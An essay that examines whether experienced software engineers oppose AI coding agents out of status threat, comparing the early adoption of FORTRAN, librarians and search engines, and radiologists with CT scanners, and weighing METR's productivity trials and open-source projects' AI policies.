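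Goldstine and von Neumann had expected a scientist, typically a man, to do the first five steps and leave the sixth to a "coder", almost always a woman. Coding was much harder than they thought, and the coders ended up doing many of the other steps too. By the early 1950s, skill at coding, the work that FORTRAN later automated, carried status among programmers. Backus recalled that they gave recognition for "an extraordinary feat of coding", or for holding one's liquor, more readily than for an intellectual insight.

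### The priesthood

In Backus's account, many programmers saw themselves as "a priesthood guarding skills and mysteries far too complex for ordinary mortals". They welcomed aids that took over clerical drudgery, but met plans to let more people program with "hostility and derision". This closely matches the status hypothesis, since the same people accepted or scorned a tool depending on whether it opened programming to outsiders.

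At a 1954 symposium, J. H. Brown and John W. Carr reported that many professional users of computers strongly opposed letting people enter ordinary decimal numbers, because they thought outsiders could not be trusted to instruct a machine. Brown and Carr were not neutral, since they were promoting a system that accepted decimal numbers. Their report is also hard to reconcile with the claim that programmers welcomed clerical aids, because converting decimal numbers is a clerical task.

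Backus's main example is the first working algebraic compiler, which Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had running at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by January 1954. Hardly anyone mentioned it in print for years, which Backus blames on the "priesthood" of programmers. His own paper suggests other reasons. The compiler made programs run about ten times slower, and it worked only on MIT's one-off Whirlwind computer. Backus himself explains that an elegant system for a single machine could stay obscure while a clumsier one for a popular machine spread. Laning also co-wrote the 1954 article that gave the compiler fewer than three of its 28 pages.

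Backus also warned readers about his memory. For years he told people that a demonstration of Laning and Zierler's compiler had inspired FORTRAN. Then he found his letter requesting the demonstration, which took place in June 1954, about five months after he had started work on FORTRAN. *Backus Priesthood* (2022) transcribes the spoken version of his talk, in which he said that programmers had felt "with some justice" that automating their inventiveness was an arrogant idea. The printed version leaves out those words and calls their opposition unalterable.

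### Was compiled code too slow?

Programmers' stated objection to automatic programming was that no machine could write an efficient program. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, treats this objection as reasonable for its time, because the early systems slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten and their promoters had advertised them as having almost human understanding.

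FORTRAN also faced a harder test than earlier systems. Older computers lacked floating-point hardware, so programs spent most of their time on slow arithmetic routines, and a little extra wasted time went unnoticed. IBM's new 704 did this arithmetic about ten times faster, which made the wasted time noticeable.

Figures that Backus gave in 1958 can be used to estimate how much slower a FORTRAN program could run than hand-written code before it cost the customer more. Programming and debugging by hand usually made up between half and three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem, and FORTRAN cut that part to about a quarter. The table applies these figures to two jobs that would each cost $100 with hand-written code.

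| | Programming $75, running $25 | Programming $50, running $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written code | $100 | $100 |
| FORTRAN at the same speed | $44 | $63 |
| FORTRAN at half the speed | $69 | $113 |
| FORTRAN at a fifth of the speed | $144 | $263 |

FORTRAN would have cost more than it saved if its programs had run as slowly as those of earlier systems. It would have stopped saving money once its programs ran about 3.3 times slower than hand-written ones on the first job, or 1.8 times slower on the second. In 1954 Backus's team thought that customers might reject FORTRAN if its programs ran at half the speed of hand-written ones, which is close to the break-even point for the second job. The figure for the cost saving comes from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary, and may be overstated, but a smaller saving would only have strengthened the sceptics' case.

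Backus and his colleagues gave five or six talks about FORTRAN to future IBM 704 customers in late 1954 and early 1955, and most listeners didn't believe them. The listeners were right to doubt the schedule at least, because the team kept saying the compiler was about six months away until they delivered it in April 1957. FORTRAN also did not "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", as the team's 1954 report had said it should.

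The listeners were wrong about efficiency. The compiler moved calculations that didn't need repeating out of loops, and rearranged formulas so thoroughly that its output sometimes astonished the people who had written the compiler. Users found that its programs ran at about the same speed as hand-written ones. A year after its release, more than half of 26 surveyed sites with a 704 used FORTRAN for most of their problems. By autumn 1958 it was producing more than half of the instructions for some 66 machines. Business data processing, where Backus thought speed mattered even more and good compilers were harder to build, lagged behind.

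FORTRAN spread quickly once it was efficient, which suggests that most of the scepticism was about performance. Programmers who mainly feared for their rank should have found an efficient compiler more alarming than a slow one, because it made outsiders more useful.

But the figures don't show that the priests changed their minds. The newer sites relied on FORTRAN most, and their programmers may have had no reputation for hand-coding to defend. Managers may also have overruled the objectors. IBM was collecting these figures about its own product and had little reason to look for people who still disliked it.

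### Whom the managers wanted to replace

The historian Nathan Ensmenger gives managers a larger role than Backus does. In the chapter on programming languages in *The Computer Boys Take Over* (2010), reviewed in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013), he describes languages as a means of controlling programmers' work as much as of controlling computers, and "automatic programming" as a promise that users could write programs without the "computer boys".

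Vendors advertised some tools as a way to do without programmers. Ensmenger and Aspray report that General Electric claimed its G-WIZ compiler would eliminate the need for programmers, because managers could do the programming. IBM advertised its language PL/1 with "Susie Meyers", a young woman in a miniskirt who had never programmed before. The claims were exaggerated, but a programmer who read them would have known that some employers hoped to do without her. She might have opposed such a tool to protect her bargaining power, which is a material interest.

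Ensmenger's *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* begins with a 1969 *Fortune* article saying that managers tended to see computer people either as mere technicians or as "threats to their position and status". So managers, as well as computer people, may have felt that their status was at risk in quarrels over computers.

Ensmenger and Aspray also note that historians know very little about what ordinary programmers thought, because most of the surviving literature reflects the views of managers and employers. Backus's account doesn't fill this gap, because he made the tool that the priests had doubted.

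### Kraft and the newcomers

In *Programmers and Managers* (1977), Philip Kraft applied Harry Braverman's theory of deskilling to software. He argued that managers were breaking programming into simple, standard tasks, and that a few programmers advised managers while most carried out other people's decisions. He attributed this partly to high-level languages such as FORTRAN, ready-made programs, and structured programming, a set of rules for organising code.

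Ensmenger and Aspray object that Kraft mistook what managers hoped for for what they achieved. Employers repeatedly announced that a new language or method would free them from expensive programmers, then found that it hadn't. The computer scientist Willis Ware gave part of the reason in 1965, when he wrote that no improvement in languages would shorten the thinking that programming requires. Zepcevski adds, in a University of Minnesota dissertation, that automatic coding made the work more complex because it let more people into the field and let them build more elaborate systems. Programmers were also in short supply. According to a widely quoted 1967 study, the United States had 100,000 programmers and immediately needed at least 50,000 more. Unhappy programmers could leave, and turnover was close to 25% a year.

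Kraft could still have been right about the average. If thousands of people with a few months' training join a trade, its average skill falls even if no veteran loses any. Some veterans resented the newcomers. Ensmenger and Aspray write that the first generation of university-trained programmers felt particularly threatened by the many people entering the field in the 1960s, and that programmers worried that "narrow, semi-literate technicians" from vocational schools would weaken their claim to be professionals.

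This is better evidence of status threat than anything in Backus's recollections. The worried programmers also responded differently, by calling for certificates and entry standards, which would have kept out people rather than tools. They never agreed on what a qualified programmer was, and the attempt failed. Programmers had no equivalent of the printing union that reserved the Linotype keyboard for its members.

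Programmers' jobs and pay flourished anyway, but their work lost some of its mystique, as some of them may have expected. Backus noted in 1976 that a programmer's superiors now knew how long a program should take and no longer regarded the work as "a mysterious art".

### Librarians and internet search

Librarians lost control of a task much more completely than programmers did. Nelson and Irwin (2014), in *Defining What We Do—All Over Again*, studied how they reacted to internet search by reading articles from library journals. The University of Oregon's *Internet search engines drove U.S. librarians to redefine themselves* (2013) gives the sample as 199 articles over 22 years, all by and for librarians in the United States. It describes four stages:

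1. Librarians dismissed search engines as a niche that wouldn't spread.
2. They accepted that search engines could handle simple questions, but said that people needed a librarian to interpret the results.
3. They offered their expertise to the search companies, which decided to go their own way.
4. They worked on search tools for scholarship and library collections, and redefined their own role.

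A librarian was at first the person who knew the best answer to a question, but by the end she was someone who connected people with useful material and helped them interpret it. Changing an identity's meaning in this way is one of the responses Petriglieri described, and it came only after the other responses had failed.

Librarians generally did not fear computers. They adopted the internet quickly, and many had built searchable databases of their own collections. Irwin, a former librarian, wondered why people with these skills misjudged the technology. Nelson and Irwin's answer is a "paradox of expertise," in which librarians missed the opportunity because they knew so much about other kinds of searching. In an earlier version of their abstract, *Defining What We Do -- All Over Again*, they wrote that librarians had failed *despite* their identity as masters of information. In the published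 version, they made the much stronger claim that librarians failed *because of* their deep knowledge.

A librarian who has spent years learning to find every relevant document in a catalogue might try an early search engine, see that it misses half of them and returns many irrelevant results, and conclude that nobody serious will use it. Her criticism is accurate, but she wrongly assumes that other people want what she wants, when most of them would be happy with one decent page in two seconds. She could make this mistake without worrying about her status.

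The paradox of expertise is therefore an alternative to the status hypothesis for explaining why experts dismiss new tools. We can't tell from the journal articles which explanation is right. Librarians stressed their "unique (and superior) value", which could be pride or an honest misjudgement, and they were writing for colleagues who would enjoy reading it. Nelson and Irwin also studied only librarians. If most people in 1993 thought that internet search was a niche, expertise may not be the reason librarians thought so too.

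Librarians could redefine themselves because people still needed help that search engines didn't give. According to the university's announcement, other occupations could not do this and disappeared, including lift operators, lamplighters and the people who reset bowling pins.

### Two hospitals and the CT scanner

In the early 1980s, the organisational researcher Stephen Barley observed how experts adapted at two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, as each began using a CT scanner. The scanner builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. Technologists operate it, and radiologists, who are doctors and rank well above the technologists, interpret the images. Barley published the study in 1986, and Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004) retell it in detail in *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation*.

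Suburban began CT scanning with a radiologist and two technologists who knew CT, plus two technologists who didn't. Within three weeks they were solving problems together. In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began taking turns in the scanning area. The technologists now knew more than the doctors and tried to teach them without seeming to. Some radiologists asked technologists what a scan showed, which reversed their usual roles, or blamed them for the machine's faults. The technologists came to think the radiologists "knew less than they rightfully should". The radiologists, anxious about making a serious mistake, became hostile and eventually retreated to their office. The technologists ended up making most routine scanning decisions.

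Urban started with two radiologists who knew CT and eight technologists who had worked only with other kinds of imaging. The radiologists gave orders without explaining them, contradicted themselves and took over the controls. The technologists learned little and kept asking what to do, which convinced the radiologists that they weren't trying. Later the hospital moved out the four technologists the doctors considered weakest, and radiologists without CT experience began to rotate through, as at Suburban. The new radiologists asked the technologists for advice, and the two groups worked out the scans together. The doctors stayed in the room and kept more of their authority.

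Suburban's radiologists are probably the clearest case of status threat in these histories, because Barley saw their hostility himself instead of relying on people's accounts of their motives. The hostility came partly from fear of harming a patient. The radiologists directed it at the technologists and kept using the scans, so a survey asking whether they were favourable to CT might have found no problem.

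Black and colleagues attribute the difference to relative expertise, meaning how much each group knew about running the machine compared with the other. They simulated the two hospitals and concluded that a new technology brings benefits fastest when this knowledge is balanced. Urban's first radiologists were too far ahead for the technologists to learn from them, and Suburban's later radiologists were too far behind to ask questions without embarrassment. The account is plausible, but they built the model to fit the same two hospitals, so it isn't independent evidence. Urban's improvement could also have come from removing its weakest technologists.

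If relative expertise matters among engineers too, hostility should be strongest where juniors have used agents for a year and a staff engineer has just started. The juniors' better knowledge of the tool would threaten her, whether or not the tool had reduced the value of her other skills. Learning to use it would remove that threat, but it would not stop the juniors' code from getting better.

### When experts came round

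Experts dismissed a tool most readily when it was bad at what they cared about, and they were often right that it was. Programmers judged compilers on speed, and the early ones were slow. Librarians judged search engines on the quality of their answers. Whether a tool succeeded depended partly on whether its users shared the experts' priorities. Customers who paid for computer time cared about speed as much as programmers did, so FORTRAN had to meet the programmers' standard to succeed, while search engines only had to satisfy the public.

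Programmers could absorb the compiler into their work because it left them the harder steps, and because demand for programming grew hugely as it became cheaper. Librarians had to redefine their work, since the public could search without them and the companies didn't want their help. Radiologists didn't have to do either, because nobody else in the hospital had the authority to diagnose. They did have to settle who ran the machine, which depended on who happened to know how.

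### How far a compiler resembles a coding agent

The early history of compilers is a good guide to some of the present argument about AI. Salespeople oversold the tools, experienced programmers remembered being disappointed by the previous one, and a complaint that was true in 1954 no longer held by 1958. People outside the trade became able to write programs, as accountants and managers are now, and professional programmers did well for decades afterwards.

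The comparison is much weaker on trust. A FORTRAN statement has a defined meaning, so a correct translation must compute what the programmer wrote. If the answer was wrong, either the programmer had made a mistake or the compiler had a bug. In 1957 customers reported bugs to IBM by telegram, telephone and post, and the compiler team sent corrections on punched cards to every site. Each correction fixed the bug for everybody, so in time most programmers could stop reading the compiler's output.

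An agent works from a request in ordinary language, such as making notifications work on two kinds of phone, which thousands of different programs would satisfy more or less well. The same request may produce a different program tomorrow, whereas compilers are deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output. Making agents deterministic would not be enough, because an agent's bad guess can make the program do the wrong thing. The FORTRAN compiler also guessed, using a statistical simulation to estimate which parts of a program would run most often, but a bad guess could only make the program slower. The engineers at the Danish company who asked whether they could stand behind an agent's code were raising a problem that mostly doesn't arise with compilers.

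Compilers left program design to people. Programmers in 1957 could move from coding to design, and demand for designers grew. Engineers can make the same move now, but agents take part in all six steps of programming that Goldstine and von Neumann described. Anthropic found that agents already make some of the planning decisions.

Disagreements about agents may also take longer to settle. A sceptic in 1957 could run the same calculation twice, once with compiled code and once with her own, and compare the times. There is no equally quick way to test whether a team will still understand an agent's code in three years.

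Even Backus, who helped to automate programming with FORTRAN, felt the loss of the earlier craft. He wrote that programming in the early 1950s "was really fun", largely because of the "absurd difficulties" that the machines created. FORTRAN removed many of those difficulties, but its users still wrote their programs line by line. Engineers who direct AI agents may write almost no code, so the fairly quick acceptance of FORTRAN doesn't tell us much about how they will react to that change.

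## Can a status motive be told apart from other reasons for opposing AI?

Engineers who oppose AI rarely mention their own status. They say the tools make too many mistakes, jobs are at risk, the work has stopped being enjoyable, they have to answer for code they didn't choose, or AI companies took other people's work without asking. Any of these could be someone's real reason, a respectable cover for fear of losing status, or both. We can only find out by looking for situations in which someone protecting their status would behave differently from someone with one of the other reasons.

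### Five other reasons

The simplest alternative explanation is that the tools aren't good enough. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises earlier research in which developers said they avoided AI because of a lack of trust, company policy and the tools' poor handling of context. AI use may also cause problems for people other than the user. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individuals were still gaining from AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains. Senior engineers see more of these problems than most people because they do more of the reviewing and are called when something breaks.

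People can fear for their jobs and pay before they have lost anything. Senior engineers' pay has held up so far, but an engineer with twenty working years left also cares about her bargaining power in ten years. She could reasonably oppose a tool that weakens it, as trade unions often have, even while her salary is still rising.

People can also miss the work itself. *Stack Underflow* (Malouf, 2026) describes a job at a large technology company that now consists largely of pasting questions into an agent and rewording the answers. After more than a decade of programming, Malouf took a coding test, partly for fun, and could explain the solution but couldn't write it. Because no colleague was watching, this loss of skill didn't involve a loss of respect.

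In interviews, the senior engineers also complained about being held responsible for code they didn't write. Someone with this complaint may have nothing against AI. An engineer whose manager's deadline leaves her ten minutes to approve a change in which an agent made two hundred small decisions might be happy with the agent if she had a day for the review.

Ethical, legal and environmental objections would apply even if AI tools worked perfectly. The developers of postmarketOS, a version of Linux for phones, object to the treatment of low-paid workers who help build AI models, to training on people's work without their consent, and to AI's use of energy and water. The developers of Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Apple's computers, think a model may have learned from leaked Apple material and could expose the project to legal trouble by reproducing it.

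### What each reason predicts

The table shows how a person's opposition should change if only one thing were different. It treats the fear that colleagues will catch up and the fear of looking incompetent for using AI as separate status motives.

| Reason for opposing AI | The tools improve | Her rank is safe | Her use is private | Her pay and job are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues will catch up | Rises | Falls | No change | Little change |
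| Using AI looks incompetent | Little change | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| The tools are poor | Falls | No change | No change | No change |
| Jobs and pay are at risk | Rises | Little change | No change | Falls |
| The work is less enjoyable | Rises if agents take over more of it | No change | No change | No change |
| She takes the blame without control | Falls if mistakes become rarer faster than code multiplies | No change | No change | No change |
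| AI is unethical or unlawful | No change | No change | No change | No change |

The first column is the most useful because the tools have improved. Improvement should win over someone who objected to poor quality and alarm someone who fears that her colleagues will catch up. It can't separate fear of losing rank from fear of losing a job, because better tools increase both. Separating them requires someone to protect workers' rank without protecting their pay, or the reverse.

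Two studies offer some evidence on this question. In SimanTov-Nachlieli's study, high performers supported an AI tool more when they read that rankings would stay the same. In Almog's, freelancers relied on AI more when their evaluator couldn't see them doing so. But neither study included senior engineers, and nobody seems to have guaranteed senior engineers' pay and then asked what they thought of AI agents.

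A status motive is harder to identify in people who also have other reasons for opposing AI. If an engineer distrusts the tools and also fears being overtaken, better tools weaken the first reason and strengthen the second, so her overall opinion may not change. This could explain why fewer programmers in Stack Overflow's polls now strongly agree that accuracy is a concern, while the share with an unfavourable view of AI has barely changed. The figures would look the same if the remaining opponents had ethical objections that better tools don't address.

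### METR's trials and the quality objection

The best test of the quality objection was a trial with experienced developers, the kind of people the status hypothesis is about. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers typically had more than ten years' experience. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years and contributed 1,500 changes. The projects were large and had strict standards.

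The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, but they mostly used the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The researchers then compared the times that developers recorded for tasks with and without AI allowed, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

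Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

In early 2025, the best available experiment supported engineers who said that AI slowed them down on large codebases they knew well, and enthusiasts who relied on their own impressions were wrong about this kind of work. Becker and colleagues examined 20 features of the trial as possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. Many of these were specific to the setting, and the researchers warned that their result might not hold for other work or later models.

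We would expect developers who were protecting their standing to underrate AI, especially after it had failed to help them. The developers in the trial were established figures in their own projects, yet they overrated it. However, they had agreed to take part in a trial of AI tools for $150 an hour, so the people who disliked AI most had probably not signed up.

METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025, covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for those ten and 4% less for the 47 newcomers, but both margins of error include no effect. The estimate for the original developers moved from 19% slower to 18% faster, so *Vibe Coding* is wrong to describe it as essentially unchanged. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall speed-up at 6% and finds that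 it ranged from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers.

METR thinks these figures are too low, partly because 30–50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them and doesn't change the rest. AI then cuts her total from 20 hours to 17, a saving of 15%. If she keeps those three tasks out of the experiment, the researchers will measure no saving.

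The refusals to work *without* AI are also relevant because the developers in this second experiment had a median of ten years' experience. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which explains some of the refusals. But if resentment of AI were widespread among experienced developers, it should still have been easy to recruit people willing to work without it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) suggests how quickly opinions about the tools go out of date. In a pilot, participants spent eight hours making a program that trains an AI model run faster. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, and because it compared the two models only with each other, it doesn't show how much either would help compared with working by hand.

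An engineer who still cites METR's 2025 trial as proof that AI slows experts down is relying on outdated evidence. That is a weak reason to suspect another motive, since she may not have kept up with the research. An engineer who has dropped that argument but still opposes AI may have had other good objections from the start. The objections that have held up best concern review, incidents and whether teams will understand their own code in a few years, which METR didn't design its trials to measure.

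### Projects that restrict AI

Open-source maintainers publish their projects' rules on AI, usually with reasons, and then have to work under those rules. They are also experts with public reputations, so if a status motive shows up anywhere, it ought to show up among them.

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, analysed 281 AI policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, and found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. About two-thirds of the policies require a contributor to review, test or be able to explain the work.

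Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, studied why projects ban AI contributions. They collected policies from 209 projects, deliberately including many restrictive ones, and 42 of the 209 had bans. Most projects gave more than one reason. The last column of the table is a judgement about which reasons better tools would remove.

| Reason for the ban | Projects, out of 42 | Would better tools remove it? |
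|---|---|---|
| Burden on the maintainers who review submissions | 34 | Partly, since there would still be more to review |
| Quality and correctness of the code | 33 | Yes |
| Copyright and licensing | 24 | No |
| Contributors can't certify that they have the right to submit the code | 15 | No |
| Trust and community | 15 | Probably not |
| Contributors should be learning | 14 | No |
| Ethics, including labour, consent and the environment | 8 | No |
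| Security | 3 | Yes |

None of these reasons concerns the maintainers' standing, but that proves little, since nobody would admit in a contribution policy to being afraid of being outdone. The restrictions themselves are better evidence. If maintainers were defending the skill that people admire them for, they should be strictest about code, but they are stricter about prose. Among the policies in Hora and colleagues' sample that address each subject, 15% forbid AI in code contributions, 47% forbid it in bug reports and related work, and 66% forbid it in comments and other communication.

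Robles and German's explanation is that maintainers can test code, but they can't tell a report of a nonexistent bug from a real one until somebody has spent an afternoon trying to reproduce it. That fits a concern about wasted time much better than a concern about rank.

Zig, a programming language, has one of the strictest AI bans, covering both code and text. Loris Cro, who works for the foundation that develops Zig, explains the reasons in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026). He says that a newcomer's first submission often takes more effort to fix than the maintainers would have spent writing the change themselves. They help anyway because some newcomers become trusted contributors who do years of valuable work. Cro compares this to betting on the person rather than the cards in poker.

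Submissions written with AI make the bet less likely to succeed. Cro describes some that wouldn't compile, first submissions of 10,000 lines, and contributors who denied using AI but then repeated its mistakes when answering the maintainers' questions. He accepts that a good contributor could use AI well. But Zig already receives more submissions than its maintainers can review, so he thinks it makes sense for them to spend their time on people who don't carry that risk.

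Better code from agents wouldn't answer this argument, because even a flawless patch from an agent doesn't train a person. The argument would weaken if agents could one day do what trusted contributors do, because the project would then need fewer of those contributors. Zig's maintainers also spend their time helping newcomers become as good as they are, which would be odd if they were trying to protect their own status.

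Zig's ban may keep out useful code. Willison (2026) reports that Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, keeps its own version of Zig and made it compile Bun's code four times faster. Bun's developers said they didn't plan to offer the change to Zig because of the ban. A Zig core contributor replied that the project wouldn't have accepted the patch anyway, because the technique has consequences for the design of the language.

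Ghostty, a terminal program, looks more like a case of status protection. Its *AI Usage Policy* requires outside contributors to disclose any use of AI and to be able to explain their changes without its help. Maintainers are exempt because they have "proven themselves trustworthy to apply good judgment". The senior people therefore restrict others' use of AI but not their own, as we would expect if experts wanted AI for themselves and not for their rivals.

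But the maintainers would also need such a rule if they were only short of time. The two motives should produce different reactions to good work by outsiders. Someone guarding her rank should fear an excellent AI-assisted contribution more than a bad one, because only the excellent one threatens her. Ghostty's maintainers allow outsiders to submit AI-assisted code if they understand it, and threaten to put people who send rubbish on a public list. They also say that strict rules are necessary until the people using AI get better, the AI gets better, or both. When they introduced an earlier version of the rules, they called it "an anti-idiot stance" and offered to help junior developers who put AI aside to learn.

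Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI contributions in April 2024, before coding agents had become routine. Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024) cites copyright, ethics and quality, and its council agreed to reconsider if somebody made a case for a tool that avoided all three problems. Better code would solve only the quality problem. Keeping the ban after agents have become excellent programmers would therefore be consistent with the policy, but an observer who thought the ban was only about quality could easily mistake this for stubbornness.

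Hora and colleagues tracked 92 project files devoted to AI policy and found that about half had changed since their creation. Of the 31 changes with a clear explanation, eight tightened quality controls and three restricted AI further. At least one project, the network-management tool NetBox, replaced its ban on AI-generated submissions with instructions for AI agents. Robles and German expect more projects to drop their bans as the tools improve and the law becomes clearer, except those that object on ethical or community grounds.

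### Critics who explained themselves

The software engineer Graham Lee makes one of the clearest admissions of a status motive. *On taking developments in software engineering personally* (Lee, 2026) calls AI coding assistants "an existential threat of sorts" to something Lee was good at and had built a reputation on. Lee had originally objected instead that AI companies were careless with copyright, that the early models wrote bad software, and that a language model could generate code but couldn't understand software engineering.

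Lee had felt threatened before, when Apple introduced the programming language Swift in 2014 and it displaced Objective-C, the language Lee had specialised in. Lee stopped working for a year, then moved to a different part of the industry, and took eight years to become comfortable with Swift. When AI assistants arrived, Lee instead asked how to use existing knowledge alongside them.

Lee's account supports part of the status hypothesis by showing that a person can have respectable objections and feel threatened at the same time. It counts against the rest of the hypothesis because Lee felt a similar threat twice and reacted in opposite ways, so the threat alone didn't determine the reaction. The Swift episode also coincided with burnout, depression and upheaval at home, and Lee described it as a threat to both career and reputation. Lee was looking back over more than a decade, and people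 tend to make their own history tidier than it was.

In *Don't call yourself an artisanal programmer*, the pseudonymous programmer purplesyringa (2026) still refuses to use language models because they keep the programmer away from low-level details that matter for reliability. purplesyringa writes that tests and AI reviews might show that code is 99% right, but wants the last 1%. This is an objection about quality that ordinary improvements in the tools may never satisfy.

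Most of the essay, however, is about who gets to be called an engineer. purplesyringa complains that people who use AI have kept the title "software engineer", while those who don't are now "artisanal" coders, as if they were practising a hobby, and calls this "an attack on an identity". The complaint is plainly about status, but here the loss of standing results from opposing AI, whereas the status hypothesis treats it as the cause of the opposition. A survey that found hostility to AI and a sense of lost respect in the same person couldn't show which had caused the other.

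### Mutz, Morgan and the 2016 election

Political scientists have had a similar debate about voters. In 2018 Diana Mutz argued that status threat, not economic hardship, explained the 2016 US presidential vote. In her account, many people supported Donald Trump because they felt that groups like theirs were losing their dominant place in America and that America was losing its place in the world, while changes in their own finances explained little.

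The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed Diana Mutz's data in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote*. He concluded that her cross-sectional data, which recorded each person's answers once, could not show how much status threat and economic interests each mattered, because the two were "deeply entangled" (quoted in *Does "status threat" explain the 2016 presidential vote?*, 2018). He also thought that her data following the same people over time were compatible with economic interests mattering at least as much as status.

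Part of the dispute was about what the questions measured. Mutz treated opinions on trade and on China as signs of a threat to status, but a factory worker who wants less trade with China may be thinking about national pride, his job, or both. The political scientist Morris Fiorina later summed up the problem by saying that "one woman's cultural variable may be another man's economic variable". Mutz had grounds for her choice, since her earlier research had found that people's views on trade depended little on their own financial interests. She defended her analysis in *Response to Morgan* (Mutz 2018), and the exchange ended without agreement.

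It is hard to separate worry about status from worry about pay in a survey of engineers because respect and pay usually go together. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 engineers whether AI will lower their standing and whether it will lower their pay, and 450 say yes to both, 450 say no to both, 50 worry only about standing and 50 only about pay. Only the last two groups help show which worry matters more. If about 30% of each opposes AI, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 18 percentage points in either direction, so researchers couldn't tell whether status matters much more than pay or much less. If the two worries were unrelated, each of these groups would have about 250 people and the margin would be about 8 points.

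Those figures are also reliable only if the questions are clear. An engineer who agrees that "AI makes my expertise less valuable" might mean that colleagues will stop consulting her or that her next employer will pay her less. If a researcher measures one of these worries with good questions and the other with bad ones, the well-measured worry will usually seem to matter more, whether or not it does.

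Following the same engineers over time would help researchers control for traits that don't change, such as a gloomy temperament. It wouldn't separate status from job security when a company introduces agents and its engineers start to worry about losing respect and losing their jobs at the same time. Researchers need cases in which one worry grows and the other doesn't. For example, an engineer might get a raise to supervise agents just as her team stops asking for her help. If she became more hostile to AI, money would be a poor explanation.

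### A motive doesn't refute an argument

Even if researchers solved all these problems and showed that a particular engineer opposes AI because she fears losing rank, her objections could still be correct. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Whether an agent's code has a security hole, for example, doesn't depend on the motives of the person who reports it.

The mistake is easy to make even with good intentions. *Loyalty to the craft* (Pronk, 2026) describes two groups of engineers at a Dutch programming conference. One group nodded along to a keynote about the future of the profession, while the other listened with crossed arms. Pronk thinks the disagreement "is not really about technology, but about identity". He is sympathetic to the resisters and repeats another speaker's remark that resistance is rational, because people fear losing something that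 has defined them for years.

Treating the disagreement as one about identity makes it seem unnecessary to check whether the objectors are right. Pronk himself writes that engineers with a deep knowledge of a language can spot a problem long before it reaches users. If this claim about software is true, it is a reason to keep humans reading the code, however attached they are to doing it.

Motives matter when we have to take someone's word for something. If a staff engineer says she tried an agent for a month and found it useless, nobody else saw what she saw, and it is fair to ask whether she wanted it to fail. If she points to the line where the agent deleted a customer's records, her motives are irrelevant, because anyone can read the line. The Zig contributor who explained why the project wouldn't have taken Bun's faster compiler also gave a reason that other compiler experts can assess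 without knowing the contributor's feelings about AI.

Simon Willison, a programmer who uses AI tools heavily and writes about them often, called Cro's essay the best explanation he had seen of a blanket ban. He could think so without sharing any feelings Zig's maintainers may have about their craft.

A motive can still affect which arguments people make. An engineer who dislikes AI for private reasons may collect every true story about its failures and none about its successes, and the overall impression would be wrong even though each story is true. We can correct for this by looking for the missing stories, which we would need to do even if she had no personal stake.

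### The enthusiasts' motives

Enthusiasts have status at stake too. The first person in an office to master AI agents becomes the one colleagues consult. An average programmer may hope to catch up with the stars. In SimanTov-Nachlieli's study, average performers liked an imaginary coding tool less when they read that rankings wouldn't change. Consultants, conference speakers and companies that sell the tools gain attention and money when people believe that AI has changed everything.

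Technical workers' claims about how much AI helps them tend to be too high. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how much more valuable AI had made their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. When the question was about speed, the median was 3 times. METR suggests that some of the difference comes from tasks that AI makes quick but that weren't much needed, such as building an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data.

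METR examined seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see the public work of only two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR tentatively thinks this is because they knew about the 2025 trial, in which developers had misjudged their own speed, but it acknowledges that its staff may have overcorrected.

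None of this shows that enthusiasts exaggerate to look important. Before the 2025 trial's results came out, METR also asked outside experts to predict them. Economists expected AI to cut the developers' time by 39%, and machine learning experts expected 38%. Economists have little to gain from other people's coding speed, and METR paid the experts more for accurate predictions, yet both groups were further from the actual result than the developers were. If people can misjudge AI that badly without a status motive, a sceptic who underrates it may not have one either.

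The fairest test for both sides is whether they revise their opinions when the evidence changes. METR had its reputation at stake because people who doubted AI often cited its 2025 trial. Seven months after publishing the trial, METR published new figures that suggested the opposite, and explained why even these probably understated the benefit of AI.
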